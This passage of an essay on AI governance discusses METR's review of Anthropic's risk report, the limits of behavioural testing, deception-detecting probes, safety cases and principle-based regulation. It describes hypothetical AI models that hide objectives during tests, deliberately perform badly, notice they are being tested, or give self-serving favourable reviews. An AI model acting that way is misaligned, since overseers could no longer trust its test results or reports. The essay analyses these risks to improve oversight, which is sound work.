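The secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since details of how a company speeds up AI research could worsen the race between developers. But it means outsiders have to trust METR, much as airlines have to trust the FAA's judgement of the Collins neural network. Unlike the FAA, METR could not refuse approval. It could only publish its opinion, and in the October review it needed Anthropic's consent to do so.

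Anthropic's report also includes a review by Claude, its own AI model, of the risk assessment. If Claude found an error, people could check it and correct the report. But a favourable verdict would be weak evidence on the main question, because a misaligned model would also have a reason to give one.

### Can behavioural tests show that something is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu argue more generally that behavioural tests cannot verify some claims that governments now care about, such as that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during testing can produce the same answers as a model that has none. In the formula for weight of evidence given earlier, the ratio of the two probabilities is then 1, so the weight is zero however many tests of this kind are run.

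They don't extend this to every claim. Behavioural tests can show that a model has a certain ability, and can measure bias or robustness to specified changes. The difficulty is with claims that something is absent. METR's reassurance about limited capabilities has partly the same problem, since a model might deliberately do badly on a test, so Anthropic needs its separate claim about concealed abilities.

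Seth and Sankarapu compared the model access that 21 laws and policies seem to assume with the access independent evaluators can usually get. Their scale runs from seeing only a model's outputs, through documents and partial access to its internals, to full access and embedded evaluators with state backing. They rated SB 53 among the worst mismatches.

That rating depends on a generous reading of SB 53's requirements. The law requires developers to assess and describe their risks, but does not require proof that a model has no hidden objective. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although Seth and Sankarapu state that it dropped the civil penalties in SB 1047, an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed. They are right that it dropped the earlier bill's requirement for a safety determination by a third party.

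The best reply to their main argument is that real models may not conceal their aims perfectly. If a misaligned model reveals its aims even once in 1,000 tests, a large number of varied tests has a good chance of catching it. Monitoring after release adds situations that no tester invented. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. Each can catch problems that the others miss. But a model's awareness of being tested remains a concern for fixed tests, and nobody knows how often a capable model would reveal its aims.

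Seth and Sankarapu want regulators to limit the weight given to behavioural evidence, and they want evaluators to examine models internally. One method is a linear probe, a simple classifier for detecting a pattern in a network's internal activity. In research they cite, such probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

These results are strong, but the probe would be harder to use in practice. Suppose a model gives a million responses and ten are deceptive. The probe would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 10,000 honest responses, so only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Researchers also build probes from examples of deception they already have, and a new kind of deception might look different inside the network. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap, and they propose a pilot within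 voluntary testing arrangements rather than an immediate legal requirement.

### A flexible argument over the whole life of a model

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York also think that passing tests before release is not enough, but they defend a different remedy, safety cases as practised in older industries. They think frontier developers have adopted the term "safety case" without the main idea. A developer trains a model, looks for dangerous behaviour and then argues that the model is safe because it found none.

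They contrast this with aircraft engines. Engineers fire birds at an engine to test it, but the engine is safe mainly because of decisions made throughout its design. A similar safety case for a frontier model would begin before training and continue until developers withdrew the model from use. It might record how they changed the training data to limit the model's knowledge of biological weapons, or why they rejected a design whose reasoning would be hard to monitor.

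This partly answers Seth and Sankarapu, because evidence about how developers built a model does not depend on the model's honesty during a test. Feakins and colleagues also reject a proposal to turn successful safety arguments into fixed standards. They consider flexibility essential because the right argument depends on the system and its setting.

Engine designers know from long experience and measurement how a thicker blade affects the risk, but AI developers have much less evidence about which training decisions prevent hidden objectives. A record of those decisions could therefore be complete and honest without showing that any of them worked. Anthropic's report already includes a claim about its training processes and a section on monitoring during training, and METR still found the argument inadequate.

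A regulator could combine the two proposals by leaving the overall argument flexible while requiring certain evidence, such as results from tests with deliberately misaligned models. These tests would show how often the developer's methods catch misalignment planted in a model, a rate the reviewer in the earlier calculation had to guess. The rate would still be uncertain for kinds of misalignment that nobody had planted.

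### From principles to rules

If methods improve, the law could become more specific over time. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues propose this for frontier AI in *From Principles to Rules* (2024). Regulators would begin with broad principles, such as requiring models to be safe and secure, and add rules as they learn which practices work. A rule might require developers to test for a dangerous ability by a set protocol. Rules and principles have much the same strengths and weaknesses here as in older industries, but regulators could choose between them separately for each duty. Schuett and colleagues think that some duties could become rules immediately.

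The proposal also requires regulators and third parties to oversee developers closely from the start, and governments to build expertise urgently. Without these measures, a company could interpret the principles in its own favour. Schuett and colleagues themselves assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.

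METR's reviewers found weaknesses in Anthropic's argument without having an agreed test for misalignment, so outside judgement can be useful before rules exist. But they depended on the company for access. A principle backed only by voluntary review may leave the public with neither a test nor an independent authority that can say no. Where verification methods are missing, aviation regulators exclude learned models from the most critical functions, but a general-purpose model has no single function to which such a limit could apply.

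Critics can also object that the gradual approach may never produce specific rules, because companies may prefer broad principles and a regulator with few staff may never gather enough evidence to replace them. Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring a review every year, or whenever independent teams had repeated a test successfully on several models. Until then, they could set rules for simpler duties, such as reporting both failed and successful tests, giving evaluators a minimum period of access, and publishing the reasons for any change to a threshold. Inspectors could check these today without knowing how to prove that a model has no hidden aims.
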